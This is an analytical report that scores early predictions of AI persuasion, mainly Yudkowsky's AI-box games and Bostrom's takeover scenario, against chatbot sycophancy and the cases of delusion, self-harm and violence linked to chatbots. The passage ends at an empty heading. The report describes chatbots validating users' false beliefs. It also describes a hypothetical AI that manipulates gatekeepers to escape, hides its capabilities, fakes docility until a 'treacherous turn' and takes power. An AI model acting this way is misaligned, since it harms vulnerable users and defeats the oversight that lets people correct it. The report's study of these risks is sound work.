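# Early predictions that AI would talk people into action, compared with what chatbots have done

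## What is being compared, and how an old prediction can be scored

From the 1960s to the early 2020s, some computer scientists, philosophers and other writers predicted that machines would get people to act through conversation alone. They disagreed about how clever the machine would have to be. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, feared that very little cleverness would be enough. The best-known prediction, which the American writer on AI dangers Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed in 2002, concerns a machine far cleverer than any person. The machine is kept in what people now call an AI box, where it can affect the world only by exchanging text with a human guard, the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. Yudkowsky held that the machine would talk the gatekeeper into opening the box, however firmly the gatekeeper had resolved to refuse, and he acted out the scene with volunteers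 to demonstrate this.

The record so far looks quite different. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Anyone could use ChatGPT, with no box or guard in between, and many people brought it their private troubles. Eck (2026), in *Millions Already Turn to AI for Therapy. Is It Safe?*, quotes the psychiatrist John Torous telling Congress that millions of Americans turn each week to AI tools not designed for mental health support. Some people came out of long conversations with chatbots deluded, and some harmed themselves or others. Most accounts describe a chatbot that agreed with its user.

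These events may fulfil the old predictions, refute them, or have little to do with them, depending on what each author predicted and how we define "chatbot", "persuade" and "played a part".

### Chatbots, approval and sycophancy

Today's chatbots run on large language models, programs that have learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and write replies by predicting how the text is likely to continue. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, stress that these replies can seem empathic or authoritative without any real comprehension or checked facts behind them.

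A model trained only to predict text is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers train it further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first pre-train the model on raw text, then show it curated examples of instructions with good answers. Next they train it on human approval, by having people compare replies to the same prompt and adjusting the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. In OpenAI's version, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update shifts the model towards the replies that scored well. The signals cover correctness and safety as well as whether users like the reply, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

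The April 2025 update shows how those weights can go wrong. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the update.

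Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant. Agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 test messages, labelled in advance whether each user's claim deserved support, and graded the replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

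The standard explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer agreeable replies and models learn this preference when they are trained on people's approval. Both of these papers, from late 2026, complicate that explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for the more validating reply in three collections of human judgments, with margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The most common result was a tie. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters in one collection favoured the more validating reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in another leaned slightly against it. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which happens after training, also raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

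Yang and colleagues tested three small open models at every stage of their training. By the end of training on curated examples, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. They concede that many of the curated examples were written by larger commercial models that had themselves been through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the small models before their own preference training began. For now, it seems safest to treat approval as one source of sycophancy among several. An agreeable chatbot is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster who blamed approval was right about the cause.

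### What counts as a crisis case

A crisis case is a documented or alleged episode of delusion, self-harm, suicide or violence in which chatbot conversations played a part. Many of these episodes involve a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's increasingly false beliefs. Newspapers often call the cases that involve delusions "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that the cases now in the news typically involve a chatbot strengthening an unusual idea that the person already holds. The person's conviction might rise from 20% to 30% or, in the worst case, from 99% to 100%, the point at which Girgis considers a delusion fixed. Girgis puts chatbot-linked suicides in the same category because they involve the same reinforcement,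 although they need not involve psychosis.

"Played a part" can mean very different things. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous, who treats psychosis, separates four roles. A chatbot may be the catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, the amplifier of an existing illness, the co-author of a story that leads to risky acts, or the object of a delusion, as when someone who is already falling ill decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Only some of these roles involve much influence by the chatbot. After reading the news, Torous had expected a wave of new patients, but none came, and he thinks the catalyst role is very rare.

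The evidence also comes from collections that start with harm, so it can show what happened in a conversation but not how often such conversations go wrong. Researchers at King's College London, whose work Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes, started from 17 cases in the media. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which were rated as involving delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has better evidence, because it uses the conversations themselves, but they come from 19 people, mostly volunteers who believed that a chatbot had harmed them. A Danish review of psychiatric notes, which Olisaeloka and colleagues cite, found 38 patients with documented harm. It is also hard to tell from these collections what caused the harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues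 think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people into heavy chatbot use, which then makes them worse.

The record also covers newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave them conversation histories from 18 affected users, and they still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals.

### Persuading, manipulating, validating, instructing

Suppose a woman has thought about leaving her job but plans to stay. A chatbot persuades her if it changes her mind by going through her savings and the other jobs open to her. It manipulates her if it invents a rumour of layoffs to frighten her into leaving. If she writes that her colleagues are plotting against her and the chatbot replies that her instincts are sharp, it validates her belief. If it tells her to send the resignation letter tonight, it instructs her.

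Researchers define these terms slightly differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is the harmful subset that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, while "rational persuasion" offers sound reasons and evidence for the person to scrutinise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adopts a similar distinction but notes that researchers dispute how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The boundary of validation is also unclear, because comforting someone can turn into endorsing what they believe. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, describes a frightened user who needs reassurance and a chatbot that affirms the frightening interpretation along with the fear.

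The main distinction for the old predictions is who supplies the direction. Targeted argument uses reasons or pressure selected to move a chosen person toward a set outcome. Validation doesn't require a set outcome, because the user brings the idea and the chatbot reinforces it. An instruction can belong to either pattern, depending on whose plan it serves.

Readers can also mistake an attempt at influence for a successful one. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants and measured separately how often a model used manipulative cues and how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. A transcript full of pressure or flattery is therefore much better evidence of how the chatbot behaved than of what influenced the person reading it.

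### Six parts of a prediction

A prediction about machines and persuasion combines several claims, and one striking match can make the others seem correct too. For example, the crisis cases mostly happened through text, as Yudkowsky imagined, but text was only one element of the box story. To avoid this mistake, this report splits each prediction into six parts, as the table does for the box claim.

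| Part | Question | Yudkowsky's claim of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How capable must the machine be? | It thinks faster and better than a human |
| Person | Who is moved? | One forewarned gatekeeper, determined to refuse |
| Means | By what means? | Text alone, with any argument or pressure allowed |
| Aim | Towards whose aim? | The machine's own, which is to get out |
| Act | To do what? | Release the machine, knowingly and voluntarily |
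| Frequency | How often? | No rate; the wording runs from "would" to "can probably" |

Each part gets one of three marks. It is borne out if the record contains what the author described. It is contradicted if the author's conditions held and something happened that the author had ruled out. Otherwise it is untested. "Contradicted" and "untested" are easy to confuse. Chatbots have swayed lonely people who welcomed their agreement, but this does not contradict the "person" entry in the table, because Yudkowsky never held that unguarded people would be hard to sway. The same cases would contradict a prediction that only a superhuman machine could sway anyone.

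### Claims about superintelligence are conditional

The capability row is the hardest to compare. Yudkowsky explicitly limits his claim to a "transhuman" AI, which he says will talk its way out, and grants that the box might work for "dumber-than-human AI". It is therefore unclear what we can learn about his claim from a weaker machine.

A weaker system's success can support the claim, since a stronger system could presumably do the same, but its failure is barely evidence against it. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds that the claim is true equal the old odds times the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak chatbot has a 10% chance of persuading a determined gatekeeper if the claim is true and a 2% chance if it is false. A success then multiplies the odds by five, while a failure multiplies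 them by 90/98, or about 0.92.

This protection weakens as machines improve. For a system close to the stated threshold, the two chances might be 80% and 10%, and a failure would cut the odds to less than a quarter of their previous value.

Some critics score conditional predictions as if the condition had already been met. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) checks the classic arguments for existential risk against the record of 2023–2025. It says that the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a sufficiently clever machine would redesign itself in an accelerating loop, has gone sixty years without empirical validation. But Good's claim was about a machine that could outdo human engineers at that work, so years without such a machine don't test it. The paper's record also leaves out the stronger systems of 2026.

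A weaker system's success supports the box claim only if believers in the claim would have expected it more than doubters would. If a chatbot agrees with someone who was already convinced, both groups would have expected that, so the two probabilities are about equal and the odds stay where they were. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the crisis cases "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. They saw no sign that the chatbots were acting strategically in these cases, which they treat mainly as evidence that training produces drives nobody intended.

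### Credit requires risk

The opposite mistake is to count present events as support for a claim when no present event could have counted against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge against the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake, since they run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, but the charge deserves an answer on its merits. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour in today's models as noisy evidence, yet list delusions and suicides among the signs that AI has alien drives.

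A partial defence is that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so one would expect friendliness whatever drives their behaviour, whereas harmful behaviour that persists while developers are trying to remove it is more surprising and therefore more informative. Barnett and colleagues reply that the harmful behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. That dispute is about what drives the machines. For predictions about persuasion, the fivefold gain from a success in the arithmetic above is legitimate only because a failure would have brought a loss, even one as small as 8%.

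A part of a prediction is untested if its author would have had nothing to concede had events gone the other way, even if it closely resembles what happened. Scoring also has to use the words the author published before the events. The box claim dates from 2002, so it can be right or wrong about chatbots. The 2025 supplement came out after newspapers had reported the first crisis cases, so it can only interpret those cases.

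## Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky began the AI-box experiments because an argument about containing advanced AI had stalled. People kept proposing to him that the machine be kept in a box until it had convinced its programmers that it was safe. He replied that a clever enough machine would convince them whether it was safe or not, and they answered that they could always say no. In *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a public mailing list, Yudkowsky condensed this exchange into a short dialogue and announced that he had tested the question in two games.

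### The argument behind the games

The dialogue skips some steps. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A box is only as secure as the person who can open it. Its builders hope to release the machine one day, so somebody must have the power to do that and must talk to the machine in order to decide.
2. Text can change what a person wants. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Humans are not secure."
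3. For any gatekeeper, however resolved, some series of messages would make that person want to open the box.
4. A transhuman AI, meaning one that thinks both faster and better than a human, could find those messages in the course of a conversation.
5. The machine would look for them, because it wants to get out.

If all five hold, locks and firewalls make no difference. The dialogue does not argue that the machine would want to leave, and in the games the person playing the AI adopts that goal. People disagreed about whether any messages would persuade someone to release the machine, and whether a machine could find them.

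The sceptic in the dialogue says that he can't imagine anything even a transhuman could say to change his mind. This is weak evidence that no such thing exists. A beginner at chess can't imagine how a grandmaster will beat him either, and he should still expect to lose. Yudkowsky later made much the same point, that a person who can't think of a convincing argument has only failed to find one so far. But the gatekeeper, unlike the chess player, can always win by typing "no", so the machine has to make him stop wanting to type it.

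Yudkowsky calls his side of the dispute the "very strong claim" that a transhuman could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Taking over a mind would presumably let the transhuman direct whatever the person did next. This is much more than the argument needs, because the gatekeeper only has to decide once to open the box, and may regret it the next day. The games could only test whether the gatekeeper would make that one decision.

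### The protocol and the purpose of each rule

The two games in 2002 had only two agreed rules, a minimum length of two hours and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller protocol afterwards. He says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half of it in both games, and he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's half in advance.

The gatekeeper has to talk to the AI player for at least two hours, and the game can go on for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. Turning away from the screen to listen to music breaks the rules, and so does a standing threat to destroy the hardware as soon as the AI argues for its freedom. The sceptics had said that nothing they might read would persuade them, which a gatekeeper can test only by reading what the AI player writes.

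The rules forbid real-world bribes and threats, which limits the test to words. The AI may promise anything within the fiction, but the person playing it can't offer the other player money or send anyone to his house. The only real stake in the original design is a small sum that the AI player pays for failing.

The gatekeeper has to release the AI voluntarily. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" as the answer to some other question, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology device that a real AI could obviously use to escape. In this respect, winning the game is harder than a real escape would be. In one later game, the AI player got access to hospital databases and permission to release nanobots into the atmosphere, and still lost.

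The gatekeeper may resist by any method, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. This gives the sceptic, who plays the gatekeeper, the defence he said would be enough. The gatekeeper also has the final say in disputes about the rules. When a list member objected that the AI player could lie about following them, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, answered that the gatekeeper himself must announce the release, so the AI player can't cheat without his consent.

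A single gatekeeper is able and entitled to open the box, and has no committee or friends to consult. A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but that would reflect poor staffing, and Yudkowsky wanted to test only the resolve of one well-informed person.

The AI player decides the results of any test within the fiction, because otherwise a gatekeeper could win by asking for things that no human can produce. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real, but the gatekeeper doesn't have to care about it.

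Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky said he didn't want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would have held firm. Privacy also spares both players embarrassment over what they were willing to try. He added, presumably as a joke, that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password".

The computer scientist Anders Sandberg suggested running the experiment as a role-playing scenario. Yudkowsky was interested but pointed out that players of a role-playing game want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI had no chance would have been a valid result of the experiment.

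### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept the AI in the box, but both let it out. The game with McFadzean lasted about four hours by Yudkowsky's estimate, well past the minimum.

Yudkowsky later described three more games. People had started to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI, the reverse of the earlier terms. His stated policy had been to play only against people who advocated AI boxes and said they couldn't imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. The new challengers seemed to him merely curious, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. Carl Shulman let the AI out, but the next two gatekeepers, Russell Wallace and D. Alex, did not. Yudkowsky then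 stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky won three of the experiments and lost two. He has not disclosed his method, except to say that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way."

### Games by other people

Justin Corwin played far more games than Yudkowsky did. According to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, he ran 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. He won many but not all.

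The best-described games come from a player who writes as Tuxedage. Yudkowsky's protocol allows a gatekeeper to type "k" after every message and read something else in another window, but Tuxedage tightened the rules in 2013 to ban both. The table lists these games and two later ones.

| Year | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money riding on the result | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not reported | 6 hours | Kept in |
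| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | 1 h 20 min | AI player conceded |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Not reported | Released |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | 2 h 30 min | Kept in |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | 5 hours | Kept in |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None reported | 2 h 32 min | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | About 4 hours | Released |

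Tuxedage later won against another anonymous gatekeeper, bringing Tuxedage's record as the AI to two wins and three losses. The arguments were targeted at the individual gatekeepers. Tuxedage studied SoundLogic before their game and tailored most of the material to him.

SoundLogic had won every earlier game as gatekeeper and had put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 1%, or 10% after hearing about previous games. In the discussion under Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another reader asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by letting the AI out. He said that after a fair bit of thought he no longer did, and described the effect as something like a phase that had lasted a while and then passed. This fits the modest version of Yudkowsky's argument well, since the AI needs to be let out only once, but it isn't evidence of lasting control over the gatekeeper's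 mind.

The two gatekeepers who won the $750 games had put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 2% and under 1%, but both came away shaken. Alexei, who had also negotiated the right to decide the facts of the fictional world, said he nearly lost a couple of times. He concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are.

pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published the log with the gatekeeper's consent, so outsiders can inspect this win. The two were old role-playing partners. Tarwedge had put the chance of a release at 0%. He opened the box two minutes after the deadline they had set, having forgotten to check the clock. Yudkowsky's own protocol would have allowed the extra time. Part of the log is a reconstruction from memory, because the gatekeeper's computer restarted during the game. An outside reviewer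 counted the result as a win, with one reservation. The players had agreed beforehand that competent engineers had built the AI, which may have inclined the gatekeeper to trust it.

Datawitch, who describes the game in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), was just as sure of winning but gave in to a housemate. The two played from separate rooms, by text only.

### What a human win can show

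Yudkowsky stated a narrow purpose for the games. People say that they can't imagine anything even a transhuman AI could say that would convince them, and the experiment is meant "to show that they are wrong". A few wins serve that purpose despite the losses, because one counterexample disproves the claim that no words could ever work.

If a human can persuade a determined gatekeeper to let them out in an evening, a transhuman machine presumably could too, and superhuman ability may not even be necessary. Hal Finney (2002) immediately drew the first conclusion in a reply on the same mailing list. The inference holds only if the gatekeepers in the games gave in for reasons that would also move someone guarding a real machine, and most of the criticism is about whether they did.

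Finney raised the main doubt. The gatekeepers said they were firmly committed, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that, before each game, other people question the gatekeeper in public and offer reasons for keeping the box shut, so that everyone could see how strong the commitment was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

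A gatekeeper in a game knows that nothing dangerous is in the box. Commenters on Datawitch's account objected strongly to this, and one asked how a release in the game could be evidence of what a person would do if they believed a malign superintelligence was waiting. Datawitch replied that the game has lower stakes but is also much easier for the gatekeeper, who only has to resist a human for two hours, whereas a real guard might work an eight-hour shift every day. Datawitch admitted that these differences might not cancel out.

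Money was the closest thing to a real stake in these games, and the AI player seems to have done worse when it mattered to the opponent. Shulman said afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious outside motive to win. On that reading, Yudkowsky won all three games in which the money hardly mattered and lost the two in which it did. If money had no effect, three wins placed at random among five games would produce this pattern one time in ten. That is suggestive, but Shulman proposed the explanation after seeing the results. Tuxedage's win at $40 and losses at $750 fit the same pattern, although Alexei's changed rules make the comparison harder to interpret.

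A large bet doesn't necessarily make the game more realistic. It pays the gatekeeper to refuse whatever the AI says, even if its argument for release is good. A real gatekeeper would have strong reasons on both sides, because a machine that might destroy everything might also cure diseases. The losses at high stakes show that an outside incentive can protect a gatekeeper against a human playing the AI, but they don't show what happens when the gatekeeper also has a real incentive to open the box.

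### Who played, and which games we hear about

Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been chosen at random from some population, three releases would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not chosen at random. They sought him out, already took superintelligence seriously, and were willing to spend an evening arguing with him while he played an AI. This selection was not a problem for Yudkowsky's narrow purpose, which was to test the confidence of people like Russell and McFadzean, though it makes the results weak evidence of how a guard chosen for stubbornness would respond.

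Tuxedage's gatekeepers were a poorer match for the original dispute because they already believed they could lose to a real AI. Before the game, Alexei put a real AI's chance of beating him at 99%, and the anonymous gatekeeper put it at 50%. Tuxedage acknowledged the problem and doubted that games against such people had changed anything.

Corwin tended to approach people himself, which partly addresses this problem. A reader of Tuxedage's post recalled, from "extremely fallible memory", a series of experiments that may have been Corwin's, with gatekeepers from outside the community. By this account, everyone let the AI out except a fundamentalist Christian, who thought the field of AI was immoral and refused to discuss it past a certain point. If the recollection is accurate, familiarity with theories about superintelligence isn't what makes people give in.

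Players also report some games more than others. One commenter on Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper, found the game predictable and never reported it. Suppose people play 50 games and the AI wins five. If players write up every AI win but only one loss in five, readers see five wins and nine losses, and the AI's success rate looks like 36% instead of 10%. Tuxedage, who had good reason to exaggerate the AI's chances, said that AI wins are the exception and that a gatekeeper should win by default.

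### Secrecy

Because the conversations were kept secret, an outsider can't tell whether a gatekeeper yielded to something that would work on a real guard, yielded because it was only a game, or agreed to report a release so that people would take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky says he didn't bribe anyone or violate the spirit of the experiment, and his protocol excludes appeals to real-world considerations, but readers have to take his word that he complied.

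Yudkowsky's worry about transcripts was nevertheless well founded. When pinkgothic published a log, the top-rated commenter began by saying that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did. They still found the log very convincing as a picture of what would happen with a real boxed AI, because somebody would let it out.

Players can have a log checked without publishing it. Tuxedage let a former opponent read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirm that both players had kept to the rules. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted reader could answer a few specific questions, such as whether the gatekeeper gave in to publicise AI risk. Either method would have strengthened the 2002 results with little drawback.

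### Guards who can walk away

The least realistic rule is that the gatekeeper must keep talking. A real guard could end the conversation, take time to think or ask a colleague. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to reflect, the protocol even lets the AI player declare that the week has passed. Yudkowsky listed variants with several gatekeepers, including one in which a majority must agree, but left others to run them. His games therefore tested whether an AI player could persuade one person who had to listen, while a laboratory that wanted a secure box would rely on more than one guard.

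Another commenter on Datawitch's post compared the game to prison, where prisoners talk to officers all day and officers almost never let them go. The comparison has some merit because the stakes are real and the number of conversations is enormous. But officers have no right to release anyone, as the gatekeeper does under the protocol. A parole board would be a closer match, and it does release people who talk well. Prisoners are also no cleverer than their guards, so their failures are weak evidence about what a transhuman mind could do.

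Others doubted that the situation would ever arise. Colin Hales, on the 2002 mailing list, thought that an AI able to argue its way past its jailer would never be confined in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, and thought a clear demonstration would make all such proposals moot. In 2024 Datawitch pointed out that companies had given their systems internet access within months of launch. One commenter thought the staff who read a new model's output and decide whether to approve it for release still play a role like the jailer's.

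Yudkowsky wrote that the results of his AI-box experiments are "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that is better than no evidence. The results show that some people who are confident they can resist persuasion are wrong, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate for humans or machines.

### What the claim predicts

The claim is about a real machine, so its predictions have to be stated without the game's conventions. For each of the six parts set out earlier, the table lists the observations that would count for and against it.

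| Part | Would bear it out | Would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A machine beyond human level talks its way out | Such a machine tries and keeps failing |
| Person | A forewarned gatekeeper, sincerely set on refusing, gives in | Only careless or willing gatekeepers give in to it |
| Means | Words on a screen are enough | It gets out only with bribes, accomplices or hacking |
| Aim | The machine pursues its own release | A boxed machine of this level has no interest in leaving |
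| Act | The gatekeeper knowingly opens the box | Gatekeepers refuse every open request, however long it argues |
| Frequency | Most serious attempts succeed | Successes are rare over many attempts |

A success by a weaker machine would not contradict the capability entry. If human players can already persuade a gatekeeper to release them, the task requires less capability than Yudkowsky claimed, which strengthens his warning.

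The frequency entry is stricter than the safety argument requires. Suppose a machine has only a 10% chance of persuading its gatekeeper on any given day. If the days were independent, the chance of a release within 20 days would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. They wouldn't be fully independent, since someone who has refused nineteen times is probably hard to persuade. Still, confining an AI to a box could be a bad plan even if "would just convince you" was an exaggeration.

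## Bostrom and Yudkowsky on persuasion as a route to power

Yudkowsky's games started from the assumption that the AI wanted to leave its box, and ended once the gatekeeper had decided whether to let it out. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained why a machine with almost any goal might want to get out, and how it could use the people it talks to once it has begun to seek power.

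### One superpower among six

Bostrom listed six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power. A system that is good enough at one of them has the matching "superpower". He thought that measures such as IQ were useless for judging what an AI could do, because even if someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what abilities that gave it.

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
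|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reach distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, talk gatekeepers into releasing it, sway states and organisations |
| Hacking | Escape through security holes, steal money and computing power, hijack infrastructure |
| Technology research | Build weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
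| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom defines "good enough" relative to other agents. For strategizing, hacking and social manipulation, he compares the AI with those it is up against, such as rivals, security experts and the people it tries to influence. For the other three superpowers he sets a higher standard, requiring the AI to substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's page on this chapter, applies the higher standard to all six. By Bostrom's wording, though, an AI could have the social manipulation superpower if it far outclassed the people it dealt with, even if it couldn't match all the world's advertisers and politicians combined.

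Some members of the reading group doubted that such a superpower could exist. One couldn't imagine what it would look like. Another suggested that the AI would study a person's internet activity and work out what, if anything, would persuade that person to do what it wanted. A sceptic replied that the Soviet Union had practised social manipulation and achieved "pretty much nothing". The Soviet example is a reason to doubt that an AI could sway a whole society, but it is weaker evidence about persuading one gatekeeper, because a propaganda office can't adjust its message after every reply.

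### How one superpower leads to others

An AI wouldn't need all six superpowers at the start. If it were very good at improving its own intelligence, it could build the abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. An AI that was brilliant at strategy could arrange to become the system that human researchers work hardest to improve. A member of the reading group added that an AI that was brilliant at persuasion could get those researchers to help it directly, and that plenty of money plus ordinary human social skill would probably work too.

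Failing at persuasion would not necessarily stop an AI from getting people's help, because if it were good at hacking, it could steal money and pay them. An AI that could only persuade could still acquire other abilities by convincing people to do the necessary work.

In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brainpower gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant does to a mouse.

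Persuasion is also limited by how quickly people respond. Bostrom and Yudkowsky calculate in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a human mind running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind could prepare each message very carefully, but it would still have to wait for people to read it, think and answer. One reading-group member noted that outsiders reach sensitive military and government information only after building trust, which might take long enough for a competing AI project to catch up. Persuasion is probably the superpower that gains least from fast thinking, at least when the AI needs to persuade an institution rather than one impulsive person.

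### The takeover sequence

Bostrom's scenario is conditional. He supposes that a superintelligence exists, that it has no peers yet, and that it wants to take control of the world. He also warns readers not to fixate on the details, which he offers only as illustration. The sequence has four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence but at first depends on their help.
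2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, and it acquires all six superpowers.
3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and hides it. It may conceal how capable it has become and pretend to be cooperative and docile. If its makers have isolated it, it persuades the gatekeepers to give it internet access, or hacks its way out. It then gathers money and computing power.
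4. **Overt implementation.** The AI is now strong enough to stop hiding. It may attack humanity directly, or simply build on such a scale that people can't survive.

Persuasion matters mainly in the third phase. The AI could use it to get out of the box and later to recruit human collaborators for physical tasks that a computer can't do. Bostrom writes that the AI could instead escape by hacking, and could hire people or take over robots rather than recruit collaborators.

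The AI manipulates people only as a means to its final goal. Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. He also argues that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. The pi-calculating AI could produce more digits with more computers, and people might switch those computers off. It would therefore have reasons to acquire resources and remove threats, and deceiving people could help it do both, even if it didn't hate them or enjoy having power over them.

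By the same reasoning, an AI with harmful goals would hide them. It would see that its makers will release it only if it behaves well, so it would behave well until they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the later change in its behavior the "treacherous turn". This possibility undermines the plan of watching an AI in a closed environment and releasing it if it seems friendly, because an unfriendly AI would seem friendly too.

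How much this undermines testing depends on how well an unfriendly AI can hide. Suppose a friendly AI never misbehaves under test and testers catch an unfriendly one 30% of the time. A clean record then multiplies the odds that the AI is unfriendly by 0.7, which is modest reassurance. If testers catch the unfriendly AI only 1% of the time, the factor is 0.99 and the test is nearly worthless. Bostrom's argument is about AIs that hide this well, and it doesn't justify ignoring the good behaviour of systems that conceal things badly.

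### Why Bostrom distrusts gatekeepers

An AI cut off from the internet is still in contact with the people who use it, first its programmers and later perhaps its owner. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), closely following the wording of Bostrom's book, reports that he distrusts them because human beings "are not secure systems", especially against a superintelligent schemer. Yudkowsky had used almost the same phrase in 2002.

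Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's wins as evidence and draws the same conclusion from them as Finney did. He accepts that real guards might be more motivated than the players were, but answers that a superintelligence might succeed where a human would fail. That answer depends on persuasive ability continuing to grow with intelligence.

Bostrom also sets the AI an easier task than Yudkowsky's rules did. His AI may "persuade or trick" its gatekeeper, so it succeeds if a false fault report leads the gatekeeper to plug in the wrong cable, just as it would if the gatekeeper gave in to an argument.

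He considers several ways to protect the guards. The builders could limit the AI to plain text, which rules out emotive sounds and images, but he expects little from this because books move people deeply without being able to answer back. They could limit it further to yes-or-no answers, or stop it from sending messages at all. But an isolated superintelligence would be useless unless someone eventually examined it, and examining it would give it another way to influence people. A machine that expected engineers to inspect it after a breakdown might choose to break down in whichever way would lead them to switch it back on.

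Bostrom therefore treats the box as an extra precaution. According to Hot Air, he thinks we can't expect to keep a superintelligence bottled up "even for a short time", and would rather shape its goals so that it would choose not to do harm even when it could.

### Yudkowsky's claims outside the box

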